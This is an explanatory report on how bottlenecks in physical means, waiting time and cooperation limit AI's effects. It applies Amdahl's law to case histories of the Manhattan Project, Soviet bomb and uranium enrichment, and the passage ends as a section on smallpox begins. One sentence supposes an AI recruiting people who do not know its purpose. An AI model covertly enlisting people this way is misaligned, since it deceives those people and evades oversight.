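# How much physical infrastructure and human coordination limit the real-world effects of AI

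## The question, and how to measure a bottleneck

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems take in and produce information. They can write software, design a molecule or plan a building, but people and other machines have to synthesise the molecule and pour the concrete. Economists, engineers and the companies that build AI disagree about how much this dependence limits AI's effects on the world, and for how long. Some expect that AI systems more capable than any human expert will remake industry and medicine within a few years of arriving. Others expect factories, construction times, laws and habits to slow the change to a pace closer to that of electricity, which took decades to alter how people worked.

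The disagreement is about bottlenecks, the inputs or steps whose scarcity limits the whole process however plentiful the other inputs are. A mathematical proof has hardly any bottlenecks outside the thinking itself, because an AI system can search for the proof, write it down and run a program to check it, all inside a computer. By contrast, before a vaccine campaign can begin, volunteers in a trial have to take the vaccine and wait while their immune systems respond. Someone then has to fill the vials, keep them cold and carry them to a clinic, where a nurse has to be on duty and a patient has to agree to the injection. A power station needs a site, a permit, turbines and a crew, so even perfect plans from the start would leave nearly all of the work still to do.

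Research fields differ in the same way. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) contrasts pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the tasks are thinking, with drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up a large share. He expects a superintelligence to speed up progress enormously in mathematics and software, but thinks it might do so only modestly in the experimental fields, no matter how intelligent it is.

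### Three kinds of limit

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks how much being smarter helps with a task, and on what timescale. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence, after the marginal returns to labour in economics, meaning what one more worker adds. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from another pilot. Amodei lists five things that may limit what can be done when intelligence is abundant: the speed of the outside world, data, the unpredictability of some systems, constraints from humans, and physical law.

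A coarser division into physical means, waiting time and cooperation makes projects easier to compare. Missing data is mostly a problem of physical means and waiting time, since someone has to build the instrument and run the experiment. Physical law and chaos set absolute limits, but most large programmes run short of physical means or time well before they reach them.

Physical means are plant, materials, energy and labour. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording, in *Intelligence saturation*, illustrates their effect with a baseball player. A better brain predicts the ball's path more accurately, but the arm can't move any faster, so each gain in intelligence helps less than the one before. Kording's example holds the arm fixed, whereas the world's stock of machines can grow. A reader argues in a comment under the essay that if robots are held back mainly by poor software, and their motors and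 joints are good enough, smarter AI would also increase the supply of physical means.

Waiting time is the time that must pass while a process runs, such as concrete hardening or cells dividing. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, notes that growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human trials years. Money can shorten some of the waiting by paying for experiments to run in parallel. A laboratory with ten incubators can run ten experiments at once, but not if the design of each depends on the result of the one before. Amodei concludes that a project such as curing cancer may have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot reduce.

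Cooperation means working, supplying, permitting or not obstructing, whether or not the people doing so know the purpose. It includes a regulator signing an approval and a neighbour deciding not to sue. Amodei cites nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but spread less than they might have, because of regulation or what he regards as misplaced fear. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though better equipment exists and everyone can see the harm in the delay.

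The categories overlap. A welder's labour is a physical means, but whether the welder turns up for work is a matter of cooperation. The categories are still worth separating because they need different remedies. Enough money and a few years will usually produce more industrial plant, but they may not shorten a trial that has to follow its patients for five years, or persuade a village that refuses the vaccine.

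### Amdahl's law

The standard tool for this kind of reasoning comes from computer design. In the 1960s some engineers wanted to build faster computers by wiring many processors together. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued that the gain would be smaller than they hoped. About 40 per cent of the instructions in ordinary computing work went on "data management housekeeping", which seemed to require running one step at a time. Amdahl thought a special-purpose design might halve that share, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. The housekeeping alone would then limit the speedup to five to seven times, however many processors shared the rest of the work.

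Amdahl's paper contains no equation, but later writers turned the argument into one:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on work that can be sped up, s is how many times faster that work becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes. If the original time is 1, the untouched part still takes 1 − f and the improved part takes f/s. The new time is the sum of the two, and S is the original time divided by the new time.

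Suppose AI makes the thinking in a project instantaneous, so that s is infinite and f/s is zero. If thinking had taken a tenth of the project's time, f is 0.1 and S is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so a ten-year project takes nine years. If thinking had taken nine tenths of the time, S is 1/0.1, or 10, and the same project takes one year. The table gives the total gain for these and some other values of f.

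| Share of the work sped up (f) | That work 10 times faster | 100 times faster | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The difference between an AI ten times faster than people and one a million times faster hardly matters in the upper rows, but it matters a great deal in the bottom row. Most of the argument about AI and the physical world is therefore about which row a given task belongs in.

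The aerospace engineer Karthik Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, puts commercial aviation in the second row. AI can help design wings and run simulations, but manufacturers must still build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, convince regulators and set up production lines, and airlines must retrain pilots and replace fleets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Duraisamy assumes AI can address perhaps 30 per cent of all this, which gives a gain of about 1.4 times, and rules out a tenfold gain. The arithmetic is right, but the 30 per cent is a guess, as Duraisamy more or less admits by calling the analysis simplistic, and the conclusion holds only if the other 70 per cent stays the size it is now.

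### What the formula leaves out

Computer scientists ran into that second problem long ago. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) describes three physics programs run on a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. The strictly sequential part of these programs was between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent, so by Amdahl's formula the machine should have run them roughly 110 to 200 times faster than a single processor. Gustafson's team measured speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 times.

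The algebra was correct, but Amdahl's formula applies to a job of fixed size, and people who get a bigger computer run bigger jobs on it. They use a finer grid or simulate more steps, so the part that the processors can share grows while the sequential part stays about the same. Gustafson's gain is real, but it is an increase in how much gets done in a given time, which is of limited use to someone who wants one particular thing sooner. A drug company with unlimited computing could examine a million candidate molecules instead of a thousand before its next trial, but the trial would take as long as before.

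Better ideas can reduce physical work as well as speed up thinking. A better molecule, for example, might permit a shorter trial. This report uses "redesign saving" to mean the physical work, time or labour avoided because someone found a better method. If a new vaccine protects with one dose instead of two, it halves the number of injections, syringes and clinic visits. Amodei gives the example of a laboratory technique that replaces experiments on live animals. He expects the other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, and intelligence then to gradually find ways around them, though never completely. Amdahl allowed for something similar in 1967. He wrote that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another in the single processor, though no one had been able to foresee how.

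A small change to the formula shows how much this can matter. Let r be the fraction of the remaining work that a better method removes:

S = 1 / ((1 − f)(1 − r) + f/s)

If thinking takes only a tenth of a project's time, as in the earlier example, making it instantaneous makes the project 1.11 times as fast. If it also leads to a redesign that halves the physical work, the project becomes 2.2 times as fast. If the redesign removes nine tenths of the physical work, the project becomes 11 times as fast. Better ideas can therefore greatly speed up a project that is almost all digging and pouring, provided they reduce the amount of that work.

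Each case needs two numbers. The thinking share is the fraction of a project's cost, time or labour spent on research, design and planning, and it shows what faster thinking alone could save. The redesign saving is the reduction in the remaining cost, time or labour due to better thinking. It is harder to measure because it depends on what the work would have required under the old method, and often nobody completed the work that way.

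### Shares of cost and shares of time

The f in Amdahl's formula is a share of time, but archives mostly preserve budgets, and a step's share of the budget can differ widely from its share of the time. An incubator costs almost nothing to run during the two weeks in which cells grow in it, so the wait takes up much of the schedule but little of the budget. A factory built alongside the research can use most of the money while adding little to the total duration.

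The formula assumes that steps follow one another, so it doesn't fit this kind of overlap well. Suppose designers need two years for a device, and builders, who can start on the same day, need three years for the plant that will make it. Finishing the design instantly would then save no time. The total time depends on the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before, and that chain may or may not include thinking.

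Jones's model works with money instead. In American and OECD figures, about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. Jones treats that third as the machines' share and supposes that machines become infinitely productive at every task they already do. Amdahl's formula with f at one third gives a gain of 1.5 times, but Jones gets 2.25, which is 1.5 times 1.5. The second factor appears because the budget stays the same, so the money freed from machine tasks raises spending on everything else by half. If AI can do only half of those machine tasks, and the rest need telescopes or centrifuges, the gain drops to 1.44 times. The second factor also depends on money being able to speed up the remaining work, and a two-year trial still takes two years if its budget grows by half.

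A task's cost share also falls as the task gets cheaper. Jones remarks that inverting the matrix for one large statistical regression would take a lifetime by hand, while a computer does it in a minute. The step is still just as necessary, but its share of the budget is now close to zero. In one of his examples, machines perform half of all research tasks and account for a third of the spending. Likewise, the share of a wartime project's spending that went to thinking reflects what engineers earned at the time. It is a rough guide to how much of the work was thinking, and it needs a label saying whether it measures dollars, months or hours of labour.

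### Three expectations

One view is that these limits will slow AI's impact for decades. Narayanan writes in slides for *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's transformative effects will unfold over that time, and he and Kapoor expect this even if the systems themselves improve quickly. A second view is that the limits will last a few years, until machines build machines. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could then double its output roughly every year. A third view is that a sufficiently capable AI will find ways around the limits. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents the living cell as proof that extraordinary physical machines are possible for anyone clever enough to design them.

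People who hold these views could agree on the thinking share of every project in history. They disagree about whether better design can do much about institutions, how fast machinery can multiply, and how close to 1 the redesign saving can get. The third view relies on existence proofs, which show that something can exist but not how many experiments a clever designer would need to make a working copy.

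The research organisation Epoch AI argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that writers have thought hard about how good AI may become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It proposes choosing a technology and defining it concretely, stating assumptions about the AI, including its numbers, speed and access to physical equipment, and then estimating the time or resources needed. For technologies that already exist, part of the estimate can come from historical records, such as those of the atomic bomb, the Apollo Moon landings and the Covid-19 vaccines, which describe what capable people had to build, wait for and ask others to do.

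### The trouble with famous projects

Those accounts come from a skewed sample, because people mainly remember the large programmes that worked. The historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, describe two that did not. Germany's wartime bomb project had Werner Heisenberg and other brilliant physicists but came nowhere near a weapon. The American Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, in 1993, when its expected cost had reached 12 billion dollars. A successful programme shows what it took to get past the limits when the materials existed and enough people cooperated, but it is poor evidence of how often those limits stop a programme. Epoch AI concedes the same weakness in its own examples of far-sighted engineering, such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation that liquid-fuelled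 rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. It says the failed attempts might give a much less rosy picture.

Humans also ran all of these programmes, and it is hard to say which way that biases the evidence. An AI might plan faster than any committee and make fewer coordination mistakes, in which case the historical durations are too long. But human managers had advantages that don't appear in any budget. They could walk the site, they had legal authority, and their workers used judgement all day. A foreman who works out a better order for the welding is doing design work, but the accounts record it as labour, so the recorded thinking share is probably too low.

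Martin and Halina also observe that anyone who invokes Apollo or the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, borrows the example's authority and its implied promise of success. People still use the comparison. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, treats the bomb project as the pattern for how governments will come to take over AI development. Martin and Halina object that the bomb project started from about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics and had a single, well-defined goal. It also had a concentration of expert refugees from Europe, almost unlimited money and the fear that Hitler would build a bomb first. They are criticising the analogy as applied to building AI, but the objection also applies to what AI might then do. A narrow technical goal backed by a frightened government is close to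 the most favourable case for overcoming physical and human obstacles quickly.

Most uses of AI will look different. The essay *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* suggests that AI may be a form of intelligence available on demand, which thousands of separate production processes combine with their own equipment and tools. Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as the better comparison. Private firms started the grid piece by piece, amid disputes over its form and who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale.

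## The atomic bomb: designs, factories and workers

The Manhattan Project grew out of a discovery in Germany in December 1938, when the chemist Otto Hahn found that neutrons can split uranium atoms. Physicists soon realised that each split might set off others and release enormous energy. American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, about six and a half years after Hahn's discovery.

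An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium, and both are hard to get. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, and separating it from the rest, a process called enrichment, is laborious because all uranium is chemically identical. Plutonium has to be made from ordinary uranium in a nuclear reactor. The project built enrichment plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State. Scientists at a third site, Los Alamos in New Mexico, designed the bombs.

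### Where the money went

*Atomic Audit* (1998), a Brookings study edited by Stephen Schwartz, puts the Manhattan Project's cost through the end of 1945 at $1,889,604,000. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein presents the study's figures alongside an older breakdown that separates "plant" from "operations". The older source doesn't define these terms, but Wellerstein guesses that "plant" means construction and other one-off costs.

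| Site or purpose | Cost (millions of dollars) | Share of total | Part of it that was plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 1,188 | 63% | 74% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% | 87% |
| Uranium and other special materials | 103 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% | 50% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% | 59% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% | 73% |

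Los Alamos and the other research cost $144 million, about 8 per cent of the bomb project's total of $1.89 billion. By Amdahl's law, if design and research had cost nothing, the total would have fallen to $1.75 billion, a reduction by a factor of 1.08.

The 8 per cent figure is rough. It includes plant, which took half of the Los Alamos money and nine tenths of the other research money, so the running costs of research, including salaries, were little more than 2 per cent of the total. But it presumably leaves out the engineers who designed the factories, who have no separate line in the accounts and were probably counted under Oak Ridge and Hanford. Either way, research and design were a small part of the expense. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that without scientists there would have been no bomb, but "if there had been only scientists, there also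 would be no atomic bomb".

However, spending may be the wrong measure of how much the project depended on scientists. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) divides the work into "insight", where a few very talented people can make sudden progress, and "grind", where money and less skilled labour bring steady progress. Scientists were cheap to hire but scarce. Somewhere between 6,000 and 10,000 worked on the bomb, while radar and other war projects competed for them, and no country could have trained many more of the best ones in six years, even with more money. An unlimited supply of able physicists would therefore have relieved a real shortage, even though scientists accounted for only a few cents of each dollar spent.

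Ord counts half a year after the discovery of fission with no serious government involvement, followed by three years of minor commitment and three of major commitment. The first three and a half years took up more than half of the time but cost about $15 million, less than 1 per cent of the total. If they had taken no time, the programme would have been finished 2.2 times as fast.

Part of the delay came from a failure of cooperation that better physics would not have fixed. In 1941 a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible, but the head of the American committee filed the report away without showing it to the scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and then helped persuade the American government to act.

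### Half a million workers

Employment on the Manhattan Project rose from almost nothing in late 1942 to a peak of 125,310 in June 1944. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, uses a once-secret personnel report to show that far more people took part. The contractors had hired about 610,000 people by the end of 1946, and more than 560,000 had left. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people, or one American in 250, had worked on the project by August 1945, though this counts anyone hired twice as two people. Ord estimates that the project took about 220,000 person-years of labour, two thirds of it in construction.

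The gap between the peak and the total comes from turnover. In an average month, 20 per cent of Hanford's construction workers and 17 per cent of Oak Ridge's left. At 20 per cent a month, a site has to hire the equivalent of its whole workforce every five months to stay the same size. Three Hanford builders resigned for every one the contractors dismissed. About a quarter of those who resigned gave illness as the reason, 14 per cent had found another job, 13 per cent complained about working conditions and only 2 per cent complained about wages. Turnover was much lower among the people who ran the Oak Ridge plants, at 6.6 per cent a month.

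The project needed government help as well as wages to keep its sites staffed. According to the Manhattan District's history of its personnel, compiled after the war, the project was the first employer to get priority in the labour market. The federal employment service sent suitable applicants there before offering them any other job. When electricians ran short, the project borrowed them from their employers for ninety days at a time. When it needed machinists and toolmakers, the War Manpower Commission made other firms release them, including firms with urgent war contracts. A worker who left while still needed could, at least on paper, be barred from other employment for sixty days. The project also asked draft boards to defer men it could not replace.

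Very few of these people knew what they were making. Officials split the work into pieces and told each person about only one. When Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, asked at his job interview what the work would be, he learned only that it was secret. James Forde, who cleaned glass tubes in a laboratory at Columbia University, learned what they were for from a newspaper headline after the bombing. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*, former workers explain why they came anyway. Jerry Saucier, a reactor operator at Hanford, remembered better-than-average wages. Kattie Strickland, a janitor at Oak Ridge, earned more money than she had ever seen, although segregation rules kept her from living with her husband, who also worked on the project. Dorothy Wilkinson had lost a brother at Pearl Harbor and wanted to help the war effort.

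The Manhattan Project showed that hundreds of thousands of people can cooperate on something they don't understand if someone else can divide the work into jobs that make sense on their own. A pipefitter needs a drawing and a wage, but does not need to know about fission. The workers did know, however, that the country was at war, that the Army was behind the project and that they would be paid. That knowledge makes the project a weaker precedent for an AI that recruits people who do not know its purpose.

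According to the District's history, secrecy also made it harder to keep workers, because managers could not tell them how much their jobs mattered. To protect secrecy, officials attended union meetings and reviewed some of the unions' correspondence. They also persuaded unions to withdraw or suspend requests for recognition, because public hearings might have revealed what the plants were for.

Compartmentalization worked less well for the scientists, who needed to know they were designing a bomb and could therefore decide to leave or to help another country. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined because he feared a German bomb, and left Los Alamos when it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb project. Klaus Fuchs, another physicist there, stayed and passed what he knew to the Soviet Union.

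### What better knowledge could have saved

The 8 per cent figure assumes that the other 92 per cent would have stayed the same, but much of that money was spent to guard against what the project's scientists and engineers didn't yet know. In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, asked scientists in Chicago how accurate their estimate was of the material needed for each bomb. They said it was right to within a factor of ten. Groves compared his position to a caterer's who is told to expect between ten and a thousand guests.

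Nobody knew which way of producing the material would work, either. James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, warned in 1942 that discarding any of the five methods then being studied might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Groves's rule was that if one method was good and another looked promising, the project should build both. Sylvain Lenfle's *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (2011) describes how the project pursued uranium and plutonium at the same time, used several enrichment methods, and began designing and building full-scale factories while the research behind them was still going on.

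The Manhattan Project built heavy water plants as one of its backups, in case the graphite reactors at Hanford did not work. The reactors worked, so with perfect foresight the project could have skipped the plants and saved $27 million, or a little over 1 per cent of its total cost.

The project could have saved much more if its planners had known that plutonium would succeed. The three enrichment plants at Oak Ridge cost just over $1 billion, or 53 per cent of the total. Ord estimates that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs. If the project had skipped those plants and got its research for free, it would have cost about 60 per cent less, a gain of roughly 2.5 times instead of 1.08. Most of this would be a redesign saving, because better knowledge would have made the enrichment plants unnecessary.

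Dropping one of the project's two routes to the bomb would have saved money more surely than time. Ord notes that although the routes were very different, their first bombs were ready within three days of each other. A bomb would have been ready sooner only if the builders and engineers from the dropped route could have sped up the other.

It is also unclear whether a cleverer planner in 1942 would have picked plutonium. In the spring of 1944, the enrichment plants were far behind schedule, and the first plutonium from a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge turned out to be unsuitable for the bomb design Los Alamos had planned for it. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around a much harder design, which worked. Ord suspects that if the scientists had foreseen this problem, they might have abandoned plutonium altogether, which would have left them with enrichment, the more expensive route.

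Los Alamos discovered the problem by measuring real plutonium from the pilot reactor, which someone had to build first. At the time, the project needed a working reactor to learn what would have let it build less, though perhaps an extraordinary theorist could have calculated the answer in advance.

Better knowledge would not simply have let the project skip one of its two main enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, because the plants ended up working in series. The gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, cost $512 million and the electromagnetic plant, Y-12, cost $478 million, each about a quarter of the whole budget. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that thermal diffusion, a third process the project had earlier passed over, could do the first part of the enrichment and feed the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a thermal diffusion plant. By April 1945 the managers had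 confirmed that it was best for the new plant to feed K-25 and for K-25 to feed Y-12. Removing any one of the three would have cut the output of the others, though nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

The thermal diffusion plant cost $16 million, less than 1 per cent of the total, and Ord says that chaining the processes improved efficiency greatly. The managers had spent two years treating the methods as competitors, and an earlier suggestion to chain them might have saved months or a good deal of industrial plant.

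Perfect knowledge of the methods then available would therefore have saved between 9 and about 60 per cent of the money. The low figure counts only research and heavy water, on the assumption that every other plant was necessary. Saving 60 per cent would have required choosing a route that looked close to failure a year before it succeeded.

### A design without a factory

In the 1960s the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons for the American government, tested whether a country with modest resources could design an atomic bomb without access to classified information. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment because nobody knew which country would be next to get the bomb.

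The laboratory began the experiment in the spring of 1964 with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use published literature and the laboratory's computers, but nothing classified. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's reactions could give them a hint. The experiment should have taken one year but took three, ending in April 1967 with a hypothetical test. The physicists worked part-time, for a total of three person-years.

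The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that publishes declassified documents, describes the result as a credible weapon design. Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, a senior designer at Livermore, had told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, was not persuaded that the experiment had succeeded. He points out that censors removed nearly all of the official evaluation, and that one surviving sentence calls confidence in the expected explosive power unwarranted. When he wrote, Frank's remark was the only evidence of success. The newly released papers show that Frank also told officials at briefings in 1967 and 1968 that the experiment had been a success. This is contemporary expert testimony, but it comes from the laboratory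 that ran the experiment, and the technical judgement behind it is still secret. The physicists very probably produced something that would have exploded, but how well it would have worked is unknown.

The cost comparison holds either way. An appendix to the experiment's report lists plutonium production as the imaginary country's main expense, with facilities costing about $60 million, several hundred staff and running costs of about $10 million a year. The design took three person-years. Los Alamos had needed several thousand people to do the job for the first time, but the experiment's participants knew that a bomb was possible and had twenty years of published science to read. Design had become far less work, but the country would still have needed the reactor, the processing plants and the uranium.

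Frank put the three physicists in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same.

### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union was in nearly the opposite position. It had detailed information about the American design but had to build the industry. It also had strong scientific foundations. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, by the economist Vladimir Shamberg (2001), describes a network of nuclear research institutes dating from the 1920s and 1930s, one of which had built Europe's first cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator.

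Soviet intelligence learned in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, and Fuchs later supplied a sketch of the American bomb with its main dimensions. The information had little effect for several years. Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected the reports were a trick to make the country waste money. In 1943 the Soviet programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

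The bombing of Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb was possible. Ord argues that this fact had been among the most important secrets of the war, because governments hesitate to spend enormous sums on something that may be impossible. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin signed a decree creating a committee under Beria with power over every ministry. The committee could take over factories and institutes, and it sent geologists to search for uranium. Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, to ask for whatever he liked.

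The Soviet Union had the American plans and took four years to build a bomb, which it first tested on 29 August 1949. The historian Michael Dennis notes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) that this was slightly longer than the Manhattan Project took. Wellerstein mentions estimates of about 600,000 for the total Soviet workforce, and the CIA thought in 1950 that up to 460,000 people were working on the bomb. The figure of 600,000 is roughly the same share of the population as worked on the American bomb, about one person in 280.

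The American and Soviet programmes used similar amounts of labour even though they organised it very differently, which suggests that the task itself required labour on that scale. American workers could resign, and huge numbers did. Beria used prisoners from the labour camps to build plants and do some of the most dangerous work, and managers and scientists knew that they could be sent to a camp too if they failed. But the historian David Holloway concludes that the participants also believed their country needed the bomb to defend itself. The two totals are not independent evidence, because the Soviet programme was following the American example, and a different technology might have needed far fewer people.

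Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, reports best estimates that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without foreign intelligence. On those estimates, spying saved two or three years out of six or seven counted from 1945, making the programme about 1.5 to 1.75 times as fast. That is much more than research's 8 per cent share of the cost would suggest, because research that costs little can still delay all the work that depends on it. However, the estimate is a historian's judgement about what would have happened, and Soviet scientists did not simply copy the intelligence. Kurchatov could not reveal its source, so he passed it on as suggestions for research that colleagues then did themselves.

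Uranium was the other bottleneck. The United States had a near-monopoly on ore containing 50 per cent uranium or more, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent, so Soviet workers had to mine and process at least 25 times as much rock for the same amount of metal. Britain and America tried to worsen the shortage by buying up supplies elsewhere and restricting exports of equipment. According to Ord, Kurchatov thought that uranium captured in Germany in 1945 brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year, which is perhaps a third to a half of the time saved by the whole espionage effort.

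Western analysts knew the Soviets were short of uranium, but they predicted the first Soviet bomb too late. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005), the CIA's analysts expected in October 1946 that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date, and they repeated that estimate in a report issued five days before the test. They had relied on prewar geological surveys, which omitted deposits in the Ural Mountains that the Soviets were already mining. They trusted these surveys over a source inside a German chemical plant, who reported shipments to the Soviet Union that implied far more uranium than the surveys indicated.

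The analysts had identified a real bottleneck but wrongly treated it as fixed. A determined government could look for new deposits and put many people to work on low-grade ore. Anyone who predicts today that a material shortage will hold back a determined programme for a given number of years risks the same mistake.

### What the documents left out

Soviet scientists could not simply copy the bomb, partly because making it required tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain from practice and have not fully written down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) argue from the history of several weapons programmes and designers' recollections that such knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. They suggest that if every designer retired without training a successor, nuclear weapons would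 be in an important sense uninvented, because a later generation with all the documents would be doing something closer to reinventing them than copying them.

Physicists tended to underestimate how much work it would take to design the bomb. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the design would be too easy. The laboratory eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not expected.

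When the government founded Livermore in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. One explosion was too weak to knock down the tower holding the device. Dennis attributes the failures partly to inexperience, but adds that the designers were deliberately trying something very different from the Los Alamos weapons. He also reports that turning an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer takes about ten years, and that even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 people at that level.

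The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment produced a bomb design using only documents, but they never had to build anything. The experiment therefore tested whether published knowledge is enough to design a bomb, but not the machining, chemistry and assembly, where much of the unwritten skill lies. Both cases fit Dennis's conclusion that a programme lacking tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it.

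Unwritten skill can later be recorded or built into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a laboratory method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work, but now laboratories buy a machine. An AI trained on text would start with what people had written down, and would lack the rest until someone recorded it, built it into equipment or let the AI learn by practice.

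### The centrifuge

The largest saving from a redesign in this history came too late for the war. Gaseous diffusion, the method used at the K-25 plant in Oak Ridge, separates uranium by pumping it as a gas through a very long series of barriers. In a 2014 article excerpted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), the nuclear technology specialist R. Scott Kemp writes that the plant employed some 12,000 people at its peak, under a forty-four-acre roof. By 1945 it was using nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit.

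A centrifuge does the same job by spinning the gas. According to *The first enrichment process, a large consumer of electricity*, on the French website La Radioactivité, gaseous diffusion takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, the standard measure of how much enriching a plant does. A centrifuge takes 50, which is 98 per cent less. Kemp writes that by the 1960s a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a military centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. Such a plant would produce much less than Oak Ridge did, so the fair comparison is the energy per unit.

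*Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp, 2009) reports that the United States led the world in centrifuge design before abandoning it midway through the Manhattan Project. The American machine could separate uranium, but it used a lot of energy and broke down after short runs, and the Army withdrew its support in January 1944. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History credits a German prisoner in the Soviet Union with an efficient and durable version in the early 1950s.

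Ord thinks wartime engineers could have made centrifuges work. The later improvements were relatively minor and used techniques that already existed, but the wartime teams had settled too early on one basic design, which they adjusted instead of rethinking. If he is right, better thinking could have shrunk the most expensive part of the project. Suppose, for illustration, that centrifuges had cut the cost of the enrichment plants by nine tenths and that research had been free. The project's total cost would then have fallen by a little over half. That saving is much smaller than the fiftyfold fall in electricity use, because the project would still have had to pay for Hanford, raw materials and everything else. It would also have depended on factories mass-producing reliable high-speed machines in wartime, which nobody tried to do.

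Existing diffusion plants delayed the saving further. After the war, the American government decided that centrifuges were not a viable alternative to the diffusion plants it already had. In 1978 France started a large diffusion plant that needed the output of three or four nuclear reactors at full production. The plant could stay profitable despite its electricity bill because it had long since paid back its construction costs. Its replacement, a centrifuge plant, began commercial operation in April 2011, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, and reached its planned capacity at the end of 2016, more than sixty years after the durable centrifuge first ran in the Soviet Union.

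## Smallpox and polio eradication

The Soviet Union needed four years to build the industry for a bomb it already had a design for. Eradicating smallpox took far longer after the discovery that made it possible. In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner showed that cowpox, a mild infection that people catch from cattle, protects against smallpox, whose severe form killed a fifth or more of its victims. Jenner asserted that vaccination could rid the world of the disease. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was an unvaccinated hospital employee in Somalia in October 1977, 181 years after Jenner's demonstration.

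People around the world took up the smallpox vaccine quickly and eagerly, but tens of millions still caught the disease in the following century, according to *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the World Health Organization's history of the eradication campaign (Fenner et al., 1988). Many governments could not keep a vaccination programme going, and the vaccine often failed in hot countries.

### From a vaccine to a campaign

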